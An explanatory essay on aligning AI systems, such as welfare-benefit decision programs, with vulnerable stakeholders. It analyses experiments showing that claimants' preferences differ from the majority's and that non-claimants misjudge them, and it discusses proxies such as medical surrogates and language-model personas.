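# Aligning AI systems with vulnerable stakeholders when the largest group's voice dominates

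## What does it mean to align an AI system with vulnerable stakeholders?

Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with people's values or preferences. The idea grew out of worries about very capable machines that did not yet exist, but it applies equally to ordinary software that decides benefit claims, flags suspected fraud or advises people who have lost their jobs. Such software affects some people far more than others. A wrongly refused claim can leave one person unable to pay the rent without affecting the neighbours. Aligning a system with vulnerable stakeholders means fitting it to the people who stand to lose most from its errors and who have little power to avoid or contest them.

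In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 20 are claimants, people who receive or apply for welfare benefits, and 80 are non-claimants. Public servants at the town's benefits office take eight weeks to decide a claim. A program could answer some weeks sooner but would reject more people who have a right to the money, and the office's managers want to know how many extra errors a faster answer is worth. The 80/20 split is roughly realistic. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) recruited 987 Americans to match the population on age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth described themselves as claimants, and they were warier than the rest of letting a program decide. If the office surveys the whole town and counts every answer once, four in five answers will come from non-claimants, who are not waiting for a decision.

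### Whose values?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the alignment problem into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. The normative part has to end in value specification, the step at which someone decides, collects or writes down the values a system is to follow. Somebody always takes this step, even if they think of it as choosing a dataset or setting a target.

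The usual talk of "human values" makes the step look easier than it is. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that an autonomous system needs to "align its values with those of the humans in its environment". In the town, those humans are all 100 adults, who disagree with one another.

Gabriel lists six possible targets for alignment. A designer could align a system with a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and well informed, the person's interests, or values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel words every target except values in the first person, so that the system does what I instruct, what I intend or what is best for me. That works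 for a personal assistant. At the benefits office it is unclear who "I" is, because the manager gives the instructions, the caseworker operates the program and the claimant lives with the result. Gabriel says he is mostly considering one person and one machine at this stage of the argument, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes more broadly that alignment research has tended to assume a single human operator.

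In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the standard definition leaves the alignment problem underdetermined until someone specifies whose values are the target. He argues that the sensible question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices. He also thinks that separating out a "normative part" does little by itself, since the label doesn't provide a way to choose between the larger group and the smaller one.

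Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can build AI systems first and add whatever values society settles on later. Much of modern AI rests on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Gabriel tentatively suggests that this method suits moral theories that add up benefits and seek the largest total better than it suits rights, which are, in his words, "claims by individuals against collectives that resist aggregation". The difference matters for the twenty claimants because enough time saved across enough applications can justify a few wrongful refusals if only the total benefit counts, but not if each claimant has a right to a correct decision. He mentions training under fixed constraints as a possible solution, though the designer would have to specify the constraints completely in advance.

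Preferences also differ from values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about values but a poor final target. The difference matters most for people who have had little. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, observes that people who have lived with misfortune may come to terms with deprivation and ask for less than they are due. A claimant used to long waits and unexplained refusals might tell a surveyor that the new program sounds fine, so it is risky to take such answers at face value. It is also risky to replace them with what claimants would say if they were better informed or better treated, because the person deciding what they would say will usually not be a claimant.

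### Where values enter a system

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) distinguishes implicit methods, in which a system learns patterns from data without anyone stating a value, from explicit methods, in which designers translate values into rules or formulas. A working system usually combines the two. Values can enter through training data, people's comparisons of responses, written rules, and the performance targets of the agency that deploys the system.

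Training data reflects the judgement of the people who produced it. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where developers train models on past arrests. Arrest records show where officers made arrests, which is only a proxy for where crime happened. The communities that bear the consequences have the least opportunity to correct the model. The benefits office would have the same problem if it trained a fraud detector on old investigations. If investigators had looked harder at single parents than at other claimants, the files would overstate single parents' share of fraud.

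The second way in, people's comparisons, matters mainly for language models, including any chatbot that the office might put on its website to advise applicants. A language model fresh from training on internet text can write fluently but may be repetitive or harmful. Companies correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe as the main method at the leading firms. In its basic form it goes like this:

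1. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one by some criterion, such as which is more helpful. Many people do this for many prompts.
2. Engineers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to give a response a score. Training adjusts it until the responses that people preferred tend to score higher.
3. The language model then goes through further training, in which it produces responses, receives the reward model's scores and shifts towards whatever scores well.

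After the first step, the reward model replaces the raters and gives each response one score. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this method assumes a single true scoring behind all the choices and treats differences between raters as noise. Suppose an applicant asks the chatbot what to do about a refusal. One response briefly suggests applying again, and the other explains in detail how to appeal. A rater who has never claimed anything might well prefer the short one, while a rater who once lost two months' money by missing a deadline would not. They disagree because their experiences differ, and one score cannot express that disagreement. Combining many people's preferences into one ranking, score or rule is called aggregation, and the training does this without anyone having chosen a rule for it. The resulting score leans towards the bigger group for mathematical reasons.

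It also matters who the raters are. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have found them through crowd-work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and contractors such as Scale AI. Conitzer and colleagues would prefer to draw a representative sample from the "stakeholder population", everyone whom a system will affect. In the town, however, a representative sample of 100 adults would again be four-fifths non-claimants. A sample weighted by how much each person has at stake would look quite different.

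Anyone can read a written list of principles and object to it, which is hard to do with a million human comparisons. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people write such a list, and a language model uses it to criticise and revise responses and to choose between pairs of them. The model's choices then replace human comparisons in training the reward model. But people still decide what goes on the list, and Conitzer and colleagues quote the researchers who introduced the method as saying that they assembled their first constitution "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

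Performance targets may matter most in a benefits office, although technical work on alignment gives them the least attention. Dong and colleagues collected examples of what governments choose to report. In 2019–2020 the Australian benefits agency announced that it had processed 1.3 million claims for its JobSeeker payment in 55 days, a volume that would normally have taken two and a half years. It also recorded 276,589 feedback contacts and put 32.1% of them under a single heading that covered waiting too long, not receiving a payment and having a claim rejected. Because the heading combines delay with refusal, the figure doesn't show how many people objected to each. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions reported that a checking service had examined 146,000 claims and that 87,000 of the checks had changed the award. Dong and colleagues observe that such reports do not state whether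 or how the systems trade speed against accuracy. Even without stating a trade-off, an agency that measures its staff and suppliers by volume favours speed over accuracy.

### Primary and secondary stakeholders

The term "stakeholder" comes from business. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, trace it to 1984, when the management scholar R. Edward Freeman used it to rethink what a firm owes and to whom. The wide definition covers anyone who can affect, or is affected by, an organisation's pursuit of its purpose, while the narrow one covers only those without whose support the organisation would not exist. Aid agencies adopted the term in the 1990s. According to *Stakeholder Roles and Stakeholder Analysis in Project Planning* (1997), a review of practice at the World Bank and two British bodies, they used it both for involving people in projects meant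 to relieve poverty and for making sure the projects ran soundly. Public agencies that consult people about AI can have either of these reasons in mind.

Ajmani and colleagues define an AI system's primary stakeholders as those whom it clearly and directly affects. Secondary stakeholders and the system influence each other indirectly. In the town, the twenty claimants are primary stakeholders. The other eighty people are secondary because they pay for the benefits, vote for the government that sets the rules and may need to claim one day.

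The older business usage of "primary stakeholder" can mislead here. Management writers have often kept "primary" for the people whose continued participation a company needs to survive, such as its customers. A company has a selfish reason to keep those people content, because they can leave. Benefit claimants have no rival office to go to, so an agency can treat them badly for years without losing any of them, even though they are its primary stakeholders. A scheme from technology design separates direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect ones, who are affected by it without interacting with it. If only the caseworker uses the program, this scheme classes the claimant as indirect, even though nobody has more at stake in the outcome.

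### What makes someone vulnerable

Primary stakeholders are vulnerable if an error by the system would cause them serious loss and they have little power to escape or challenge the error. A program that selects large companies for tax audits affects those companies directly, but they are not vulnerable in this sense because they employ accountants and lawyers who can respond to an audit.

Writers disagree about whether vulnerability belongs to groups or to situations. Rules for medical research have traditionally named groups that need extra protection, such as children and prisoners. These lists are easy to apply, and an inspector can check whether a developer consulted the people on them. They also cover disadvantages that follow a person from one setting to the next. Ajmani and colleagues report a related criticism that a category as broad as "everyone the system affects" may neglect marginalisation.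 They report that some scholars who bring critical race theory to technology design therefore hold that marginalised groups must count as key stakeholders.

The argument for defining vulnerability by situation rather than by a list of groups is that a list includes some people who are not vulnerable and leaves out others who are. It groups a claimant who can live on savings until a mistaken refusal is corrected with one who is behind on the rent and cannot wait. It leaves out an engineer who lost her job last week and has no savings. Labels can also lead officials to stereotype every member of a group as helpless.

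Which view is more useful depends on how often disadvantages occur together. A group label is informative where the same people tend to be poor, disabled and distrustful of officials, but mostly misleading elsewhere. Defining vulnerability by what a person could lose from a particular system, and by their power to contest it, is closer to the situational view. Research rarely measures this directly, because researchers can ask whether someone claims benefits much more easily than they can establish what a wrong refusal would do to them. They therefore use "claimant" as a rough marker for a group in which some people have far more to lose than others.

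### Larger, better understood, more powerful

Dong and colleagues warn that a welfare system may end up aligned with "the largest, best understood, least vulnerable group". The phrase combines separate advantages, all of which non-claimants have. A group is dominant when its preferences carry the most weight, which can be because it is large, well understood, or influential.

Numbers matter when someone counts or averages responses, as in the office's survey. Understanding matters when designers guess what claimants want without consulting them, because the result then depends on how well they guess. Dong and colleagues found that non-claimants were worse at predicting claimants than claimants were at predicting non-claimants, a pattern they call asymmetric insight. Claimants would face this disadvantage even in a town with fifty people in each group. Power is the ability to settle the matter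 regardless of any count or guess, by choosing the supplier, setting the target, or switching the program off.

Suppose the town office has three managers. They are a tiny minority, and most residents don't know what pressures they work under, but they can still influence whom the program serves. If they write a contract that pays the supplier per claim processed, the program will serve their need for throughput, and neither the eighty nor the twenty will have had any say. LaCroix's framework can account for this case. He borrows from economics the idea of a principal, a person on whose behalf an agent acts, and notes that a system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent while still serving one set of principals at the expense of others.

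These problems need different remedies. Giving each claimant's survey answer four times the weight would offset the larger group's numbers but wouldn't change the contract. Interviewing claimants would improve the designers' guesses, but the managers could still ignore the interviews. Even in a poor district where 60% of adults claim benefits, claimants would be the majority and still have no say in choosing the program that decides their claims.

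## What did the experiments with welfare claimants find?

Dong and colleagues asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about trading accuracy for speed, much the same question the town's managers face. They ran three studies, in February 2022, September 2022 and December 2024, and published them in *Nature Communications* in July 2025. All the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each study included claimants and non-claimants, and the researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to answer either from their own position or from the other group's. The researchers could then compare what each group wanted with what the other group thought it wanted.

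### A representative sample of Americans

The first study involved 987 Americans, about a fifth of them claimants. Each participant read 36 descriptions of an AI program that could handle a benefit application instead of a public servant. Public servants took eight weeks on average. The program was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections, in steps of five. Participants saw every combination of speed and error rate in random order and rated their preference for each from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

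People answering as claimants read "You are applying for a social benefit", while people answering as taxpayers read that someone else in their city was applying. So when people answered from their own perspective, claimants judged their own application and non-claimants judged a stranger's.

On average, the 506 people who answered from their own position would accept up to 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week less of waiting. An agency could use that figure to weigh speed against wrongful refusals. If 1,000 people with a right to the benefit applied to the town office, a program that answered three weeks sooner could wrongly refuse 72 more of them and still match the average preference.

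In all 36 cases, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the program. The gap averaged 5.9 points and ranged from 0.3 to 12.8. It was widest where the program saved little time and made few extra errors.

Each group also misjudged the other. Dong and colleagues subtracted each group's actual average from the other group's guesses. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 8.4), and claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points (0.5 to 9.2). The claimants' figure is imprecise because only 95 of them made predictions, and the intervals overlap too much for this study alone to show that claimants are the better judges.

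These averages show that neither group adjusted its answers much when guessing for the other. If the claimants' own average were 30, the non-claimants' would be 35.9. Non-claimants would then have guessed 36.4 for claimants, almost exactly their own answer, and claimants would have guessed 31.1 for non-claimants, also close to their own. The instructions may be partly responsible. The researchers did not pay for accurate guesses in this study, and a non-claimant who reads "You are applying for a social benefit" may well say what he himself would want instead of predicting what current claimants want.

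The 5.9-point gap had more to do with who was answering than with whose application the question described. Changing the wording moved each group's average by about a point at most. It should have moved the answers much more if the gap arose because claimants were thinking about their own money and non-claimants about somebody else's.

### British claimants and paid predictions

The second study concerned Universal Credit, a British benefit for low-income households. This time the researchers recruited claimants and non-claimants in nearly equal numbers. They dropped people who gave inconsistent answers about whether they received the benefit, which left 1,462 participants, 48% of them claimants. Public servants took four weeks to decide, while the program was zero to three weeks faster and made 0% to 20% more false rejections. Participants rated the 20 combinations of speed and error on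 the same 100-point scale.

Even a program exactly as fast and accurate as public servants scored 45.4 on average, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. Participants treated a week's less waiting as worth 5 percentage points more false rejections, about twice the American figure. A week is a quarter of a four-week wait but an eighth of an eight-week one, so people may have been judging the proportion of the wait they would save. Differences in the country, the benefit and the range of options could also have contributed.

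Claimants were again less willing in every case, by 0.1 to 8.7 points and by 5.7 on average. The predictions differed from the American ones and are the clearest evidence of asymmetric insight in the three studies. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 5.7. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, and the interval included zero. If claimants' average was again 30, non-claimants' average would be 35.7. Claimants would then have guessed 34.8 for non-claimants, and non-claimants would have guessed 34.2 for claimants, which is only 1.5 points below their own group's average when the real difference was 5.7.

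Dong and colleagues stress that non-claimants guessed badly even though they had a financial incentive to guess well. That incentive was small. Participants earned an extra £0.03 for each guess within five points of the other group's average, so accurate guesses on all 20 cases would have added £0.60 to a fee of £1.60. The five-point tolerance was also generous relative to the gap between the groups, because wherever their averages were less than five points apart, participants could have earned the bonus by entering their own group's average.

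The researchers also tested whether non-claimants predicted claimants' answers better if they said they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a current claimant, or were likely to claim soon. They found no credible evidence that any of these helped. Only 371 non-claimants made predictions, and fewer had any one of these experiences, so the study could have missed a small improvement. But if knowing a claimant made people good at predicting claimants' answers, some sign of it should have appeared.

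Telling participants that an applicant could appeal to public servants against the program's decision didn't change their preferences significantly either, compared with participants who weren't told, even though those who were told said afterwards that they believed it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) adds that the information slightly increased trust, but the article's main text reports no such increase. The result is limited because a line of text about a hypothetical appeal gives people no reason to think that the appeal would be quick, or that the official would do more than confirm the program's decision. A claimant who had once won an appeal might react differently to a real offer of one.

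For each program, participants also said how their trust in the government would change if it replaced public servants with that program. The less they liked a program, the more trust they expected to lose, with correlations of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. Lost trust was more closely related to extra errors than to slowness. But participants answered the two questions together 20 times in a row, which probably encouraged them to keep their answers consistent. The researchers say they did not test how trust would change if a government disclosed more or less about its system.

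### Choosing between two programs

Dong and colleagues ran the third study while the journal was considering their article, which they had submitted in May 2024 with the other two studies complete. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. The participants were 800 Americans, half of them welfare claimants. Each saw 30 pairs of AI programs and picked one from each pair.

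Public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of claims. The programs were up to 50% faster but had up to a 50% higher chance of false rejection. The researchers translated these percentages for participants, explaining, for example, that a 10% higher chance of false rejection meant a false rejection rate of 33%.

The table gives the results for the 402 people who answered from their own position. Each number shows how many percentage points more or less likely participants were to pick a program with that feature than one that matched public servants on it.

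| Difference from public servants | Faster: claimants | Faster: non-claimants | More false rejections: claimants | More false rejections: non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | +6 | −12 | −11 |
| 20% | +5 | +9 | −25 | −26 |
| 30% | +7 | +12 | −35 | −39 |
| 40% | +7 | +16 | −48 | −53 |
| 50% | +11 | +19 | −58 | −64 |

Claimants and non-claimants both cared far more about errors than about speed. They differed mainly over speed, to which claimants gave 50.6% less weight than non-claimants did. They were close on errors, to which claimants gave 9.1% less weight over all levels. Non-claimants penalised programs with 30%, 40% or 50% more false rejections significantly more than claimants did.

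Claimants demanded more accuracy than non-claimants in return for a given gain in speed because speed mattered less to them, so it would be wrong to conclude that they care more about errors. For each percentage point of extra speed, claimants would accept a 0.2-point increase in errors and non-claimants a 0.3-point increase. The first American study also suggests that errors did not trouble claimants more. If they had, the gap between the groups should have grown as errors became more common, but it was widest where extra errors were few. (Once a program makes many errors, though, both groups may dislike it so much that there is little room left for a gap.) When Dong and colleagues discuss the limits of their work, they describe claimants as more averse to "welfare AI programs and their mistakes", but their third study does not support the part about mistakes.

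Claimants valued speed less than non-claimants did, which is odd because claimants are the ones waiting for the money. The researchers suggest that claimants may prioritise other things that non-claimants fail to recognise, but the study varied only speed and accuracy, so it could not show what those things are.

The predictions were also less one-sided than in the British study. Claimants were clearly better than non-claimants at predicting the other group's view of speed, but not its view of accuracy. Non-claimants choosing on claimants' behalf overestimated the weight that claimants gave to speed by 8.2 percentage points and to accuracy by 4.9. Claimants underestimated the weight that non-claimants gave to accuracy by 8.0 points, while their error on speed was only 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

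This study also does not confirm that claimants are more averse to AI, because both options in each pair were AI programs and participants could not choose a public servant. The evidence for greater aversion comes only from the first two studies.

The third study also complicates the trade-off between speed and errors that an agency might infer from the first. On average, people would accept 0.2 percentage points more errors for each percentage point of speed, where the errors are a proportion of the existing 30%. Cutting three weeks from a 40-day wait saves 37.5% of the time, so at that rate people would accept a rise in false rejections from 30% to about 32%. Out of 1,000 entitled applicants in the town, that is roughly 22 extra wrongful refusals, compared with 72 using the first study's figure. The article describes no human error rate for the first study, so participants may have read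 "5% more false rejections" as a proportion of an unknown number of errors, not as five more people in every hundred. This probably explains the difference, and if they did read it that way, the two studies nearly agree. An office that based its program on such a survey would need to establish which reading participants had in mind, because this affects the number of wrongful refusals more than the difference between claimants and non-claimants does.

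### What averaging does to the gap

Suppose the office ignores who gave which answer and takes the average. If claimants make up a share *s* of the sample and the two groups' averages are *d* points apart, the pooled average lies (1 − *s*) × *d* points from the claimants' average and *s* × *d* points from the non-claimants'. Among the Americans who answered for themselves in the first study, 21% were claimants and the gap was 5.9 points, so the distances are:

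- from claimants, 0.79 × 5.9 = 4.7 points
- from non-claimants, 0.21 × 5.9 = 1.2 points

The pooled average is almost four times as far from the claimants' average as from the non-claimants'. In the case where the two groups differ most, by 12.8 points, it is 10.1 points from the claimants' average and 2.7 from the non-claimants'.

Pooling the answers leads the office to overrule claimants only when its cut-off falls in the 4.7 points between their average and the pooled one. Suppose the office will buy the program if the average answer is above 50. If claimants average 47 and non-claimants 52.9, the pooled average is 51.7, and the office buys a program that claimants on the whole don't want. If claimants average 40 and non-claimants 45.9, the pooled average is 44.7, and the office keeps its public servants, as both groups prefer.

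In the American sample, asking non-claimants to answer as claimants would not have helped the office. Their guesses were 6.4 points too high, further from claimants' real answers than the average of everyone's own preferences.

Dong and colleagues base their warning on these two findings together. If claimants want something different, and others misjudge what it is, a system that serves the larger group risks "silencing the voice of the smallest, least understood, most vulnerable group", even though claimants are its primary stakeholders. The researchers think this could happen even when non-claimants try to defend claimants' interests, because non-claimants might influence policy without realising that they have misunderstood what claimants want. The researchers recommend involving potential claimants in the design, or finding technical ways to build in their preferences, and advise against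 relying on other people's empathy.

The warning is hypothetical, since the researchers did not observe any agency basing a program on a survey average. They accept that public preferences may not directly dictate how a system works, but they expect public opinion to act through politics, by shaping the laws and regulations that agencies must follow. They also say that their findings are no reason to keep AI out of welfare offices until it is perfect, because public servants also make errors and may discriminate against particular groups.

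### How much weight the findings can bear

The differences between claimants and non-claimants are modest. British answers about the program that matched public servants had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the average gap between the two groups. If answers in the other cases were as spread out and roughly followed a bell curve, a random claimant would be warier of the program than a random non-claimant only about 56% of the time. Many claimants are keener on AI than the typical non-claimant. The press release describes "a clear divide", which is hard to reconcile with so much overlap.

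Claimants were less willing in all 56 cases across two countries, and small average differences can still matter if they are always in the same direction. The consistency is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people rated every case within a study, and someone who dislikes AI in general will give a low score each time.

Before the British study, the researchers preregistered three predictions, putting them on public record before they had the results. Only the prediction that non-claimants would be poor judges of claimants' preferences held up. The researchers had also expected participants to fall into subgroups with distinct patterns of answers, whatever their claimant status, but no particular number of subgroups fitted the data significantly better than the others. This fits the picture of overlapping groups, because claimant status helps predict a person's answer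 but the sample did not divide into clear camps. The third prediction was that people would accept fewer than 5 extra percentage points of false rejections to save a week of waiting. Participants accepted 5, so they were more tolerant of errors than the researchers had expected. That result has little bearing on the gap between claimants and non-claimants, but it does suggest that an agency following the average could go quite far in trading accuracy for speed.

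In the preprint of *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) state that they did not preregister the first study, which was American, and that readers should treat its analyses as exploratory. The later journal version omits this caution. The caution matters because the representative sample, the 5.9-point gap and the averaging arithmetic all come from that study. However, the British study found a gap of almost the same size, so the American result is unlikely to be a fluke.

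The wording of the findings became more careful over time. In the 2023 workshop abstract *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong wrote that non-claimants "have no insights" into claimants' preferences. The 2024 preprint repeated the claim and described claimants as "much less willing" to accept AI. In the journal article, claimants are simply "less willing", and their estimates of non-claimants' preferences are "closer to the truth than the reverse". A working paper by Dong and colleagues dated September 2025 still uses "no insights", but it seems to be an earlier draft of the journal article. The journal wording fits the data better, because non-claimants in the British study adjusted their guesses in the right direction, though not by enough, and claimants made sizeable errors in both American studies.

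The samples also leave out claimants who can't use a computer, read the language well or find time for surveys, since paid online studies require all three. These claimants are probably more exposed than most to a badly designed automated system. If they are warier of AI than the claimants on Prolific, the true gap is larger than 5.9 points, but nobody can tell from these data. Matching the first sample to the population on age, sex and ethnicity doesn't solve this. Participants' own claims also didn't depend on their answers, so they might choose differently with a month's rent at stake.

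The researchers could randomly assign which perspective people took but not who was a claimant, so the gap may partly reflect differences in income, education, age or politics. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the team took such factors into account, but the article's main results don't show how much of the gap remains after adjusting for them. Claimants' wariness may also have as much to do with the government as with AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that in several studies people's trust in AI depended on their trust in the institution using it. A claimant who has had bad experiences with a benefits agency might suspect that it wants the program in order to refuse more people. General distrust of the agency is a less convincing explanation, since the alternative was the same agency's staff. If claimants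 doubt the town office's motives, a more accurate program would do little to reassure them.

The same team ran all three studies and recruited participants through one website, and there seems to be no independent replication or published reply yet. The team has announced further work in Denmark, where it plans to use the national statistics office's infrastructure to reach vulnerable people and ask about a wider range of public decisions. That might bring in claimants who would never join an online panel.

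## Can other people, or a language model, speak for a vulnerable group?

If the town's managers don't want to survey claimants, they could ask a proxy, a person or model that states preferences on behalf of someone else. Non-claimants made poor proxies in the claimant studies. The reason matters because information or effort would correct only some kinds of mistake.

### Why outsiders guess wrong

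The best-established explanation is false consensus, people's tendency to assume that others would choose as they do. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both the students who agreed and those who refused thought that most others would make the same choice they did. The effect has replicated well. In *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), dozens of laboratories repeated 28 published findings, and two written scenarios from the 1977 paper produced the effect again.

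Psychologists disagree about whether it is a mistake to predict other people's choices from one's own. Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence about what people choose, and that someone with no other information should use it. On that view, a non-claimant who knows nothing about claimants reasons sensibly when he gives his own answer as theirs, though he will still be wrong.

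False consensus doesn't explain asymmetric insight, because it should mislead both groups equally. Power might explain it, which would fit the British result, since taxpayers and officials have power over claimants. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked some participants to recall having power over another person and others to recall being in another person's power. Everyone then drew a letter E on their forehead. Those who had recalled having power more often drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to an onlooker. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment at about twenty universities for *Many Labs 3* and found practically no effect. Years of never having to think about the benefits office might still make people worse at seeing a claimant's perspective, even if a few minutes of remembering power doesn't, but the forehead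 experiment is no longer good evidence for this.

Standpoint theory is a philosophical account of the same asymmetry. Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and other feminist philosophers developed it from the 1980s onward, drawing partly on Marx. They hold that people's social position affects what they can know, and that people at the bottom of a hierarchy can come to understand parts of it better than those at the top. For example, a claimant has to learn how officials think to get paid, but a taxpayer has no such need to understand claimants. Most defenders add that this understanding takes effort and doesn't come automatically with being poor. Critics reply that members of a disadvantaged group often disagree, and that disadvantage can also keep people from information they need. No single experiment could settle the matter, but the British claimant study fits the theory better than the two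 American ones, in which claimants made sizeable errors of their own.

The asymmetry could also arise from the groups' sizes, without any special insight. Non-claimants outnumber claimants four to one in the town, so a claimant has plenty of chances to learn what non-claimants think, while many non-claimants may hardly know a claimant. But if this were the explanation, non-claimants who know a claimant should guess better, and the British study found no sign of that.

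Trying harder to imagine another person's view doesn't seem to help much either. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran more than twenty experiments in which they told some participants to put themselves in another person's position. The tasks included reading emotions, spotting lies and predicting a partner's preferences. Participants given this instruction were no more accurate than the rest, and if anything slightly less, though it sometimes made them more confident. In a final experiment, people who could talk to their partner about their views predicted those views better. Only that one experiment tested asking, though its result is unsurprising. Many experiments tested imagining, but one team ran them all. If the findings apply to design work, telling designers to imagine life on benefits may make them more confident without making their guesses more accurate.

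### People who cannot say what they want

When a patient is in a coma, doctors ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgment. Research on surrogates measures how well people can speak for someone they know intimately, which is far easier than speaking for a group of strangers.

In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the researchers used hypothetical cases because nobody can check a surrogate's choice against the wishes of an unconscious person. A patient who could still answer said whether she would want, for instance, a ventilator after a severe stroke, and her surrogate separately predicted her answer. The studies covered 2,595 pairs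 of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Over 90% of the scenarios were about treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

Surrogates were right 68% of the time (confidence interval 63% to 72%), according to a summary of the review in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. Their accuracy was 79% when the scenario involved the patient's current health but only 58% when it involved dementia. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right 50% of the time, so surrogates added little in dementia scenarios, where patients are likely to need them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median agreement of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

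Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates know what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were 96% accurate about whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug over no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always said yes would have scored 97.5%. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who did not want it. The study also reports kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.18 for the drug and −0.02 for joining one type of clinical trial. A proxy can be highly accurate overall by knowing what most people want, yet be wrong about nearly everyone who wants something else. An office that tested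 its proxies for claimants by overall accuracy could easily overlook those errors.

Families could talk beforehand, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. The 2006 review found no benefit from one-off informal conversations. *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, cites research in which the only effect of discussion was to make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". But the dementia review includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were on average 29% more accurate, and another in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. The studies that found little or no benefit are hard to reconcile with the finding that asking works. A possible reason is that a general talk about not wanting to be a burden doesn't settle whether the patient would accept a feeding tube for a month.

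Surrogates' confidence is a poor guide to how well they represent patients. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which patients and surrogates agreed on the goals of care in 35% of cases, and agreement had little to do with how confident the surrogates were. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white educated American women, put the patient's well-being ahead of the patient's preferences. Some surrogates who appear to mispredict a patient's preferences may therefore have been trying to protect the patient's well-being instead.

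Professionals can judge a patient's wishes less accurately than relatives do. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a hospital study in which the orders in the medical record matched patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. Doctors also tend to rate life with a disability lower than disabled people do. Gerhart and colleagues (1994) asked emergency staff whether they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, and 18% said yes, compared with 92% of people who had such an injury. When Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 American physicians, about 82% thought that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people.

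Some of the gap between staff and patients may arise because people who died of their injuries or refused treatment could not answer. Some of it may be adaptation, which Gabriel worried about in people who come to terms with deprivation. But anyone who dismisses contented answers as mere adaptation could use the same reasoning to overrule every disabled person who disagrees. People with the injury also know what their days are like, and the staff do not. A program that used doctors' ratings to ration treatment would undervalue the patients whose treatment it was rationing.

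Infants have no earlier wishes to reconstruct, so parents can only judge what is good for the child. Older children can fill in simple questionnaires, so researchers can compare their answers with their parents'. Eiser and Morse (2001), in *Can Parents Rate Their Child's Health-Related Quality of Life?*, found that parents agreed with their children more about physical functioning than about emotional or social life. A proxy seems to do best on what an observer can see. In the benefits office, a caseworker can count the weeks a claimant has waited, but he will find it harder to say whether she dreads another week of waiting more than a refusal.

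### Language models that answer as someone else

A language model is the cheapest proxy available. A researcher gives it a description of a person, called a persona, such as a 40-year-old woman on a low income, and tells it to answer as that person. *Polypersona* (2025) gives the usual motive: surveys are getting more expensive and fewer people take part.

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the backgrounds of thousands of respondents to an American election survey and asked it how each would vote. Park Jae-hyuk (2026), writing in the Korean newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo*, reports that the model's predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. These correlations are high, but the backgrounds included people's ideology, which strongly predicts how Americans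 vote.

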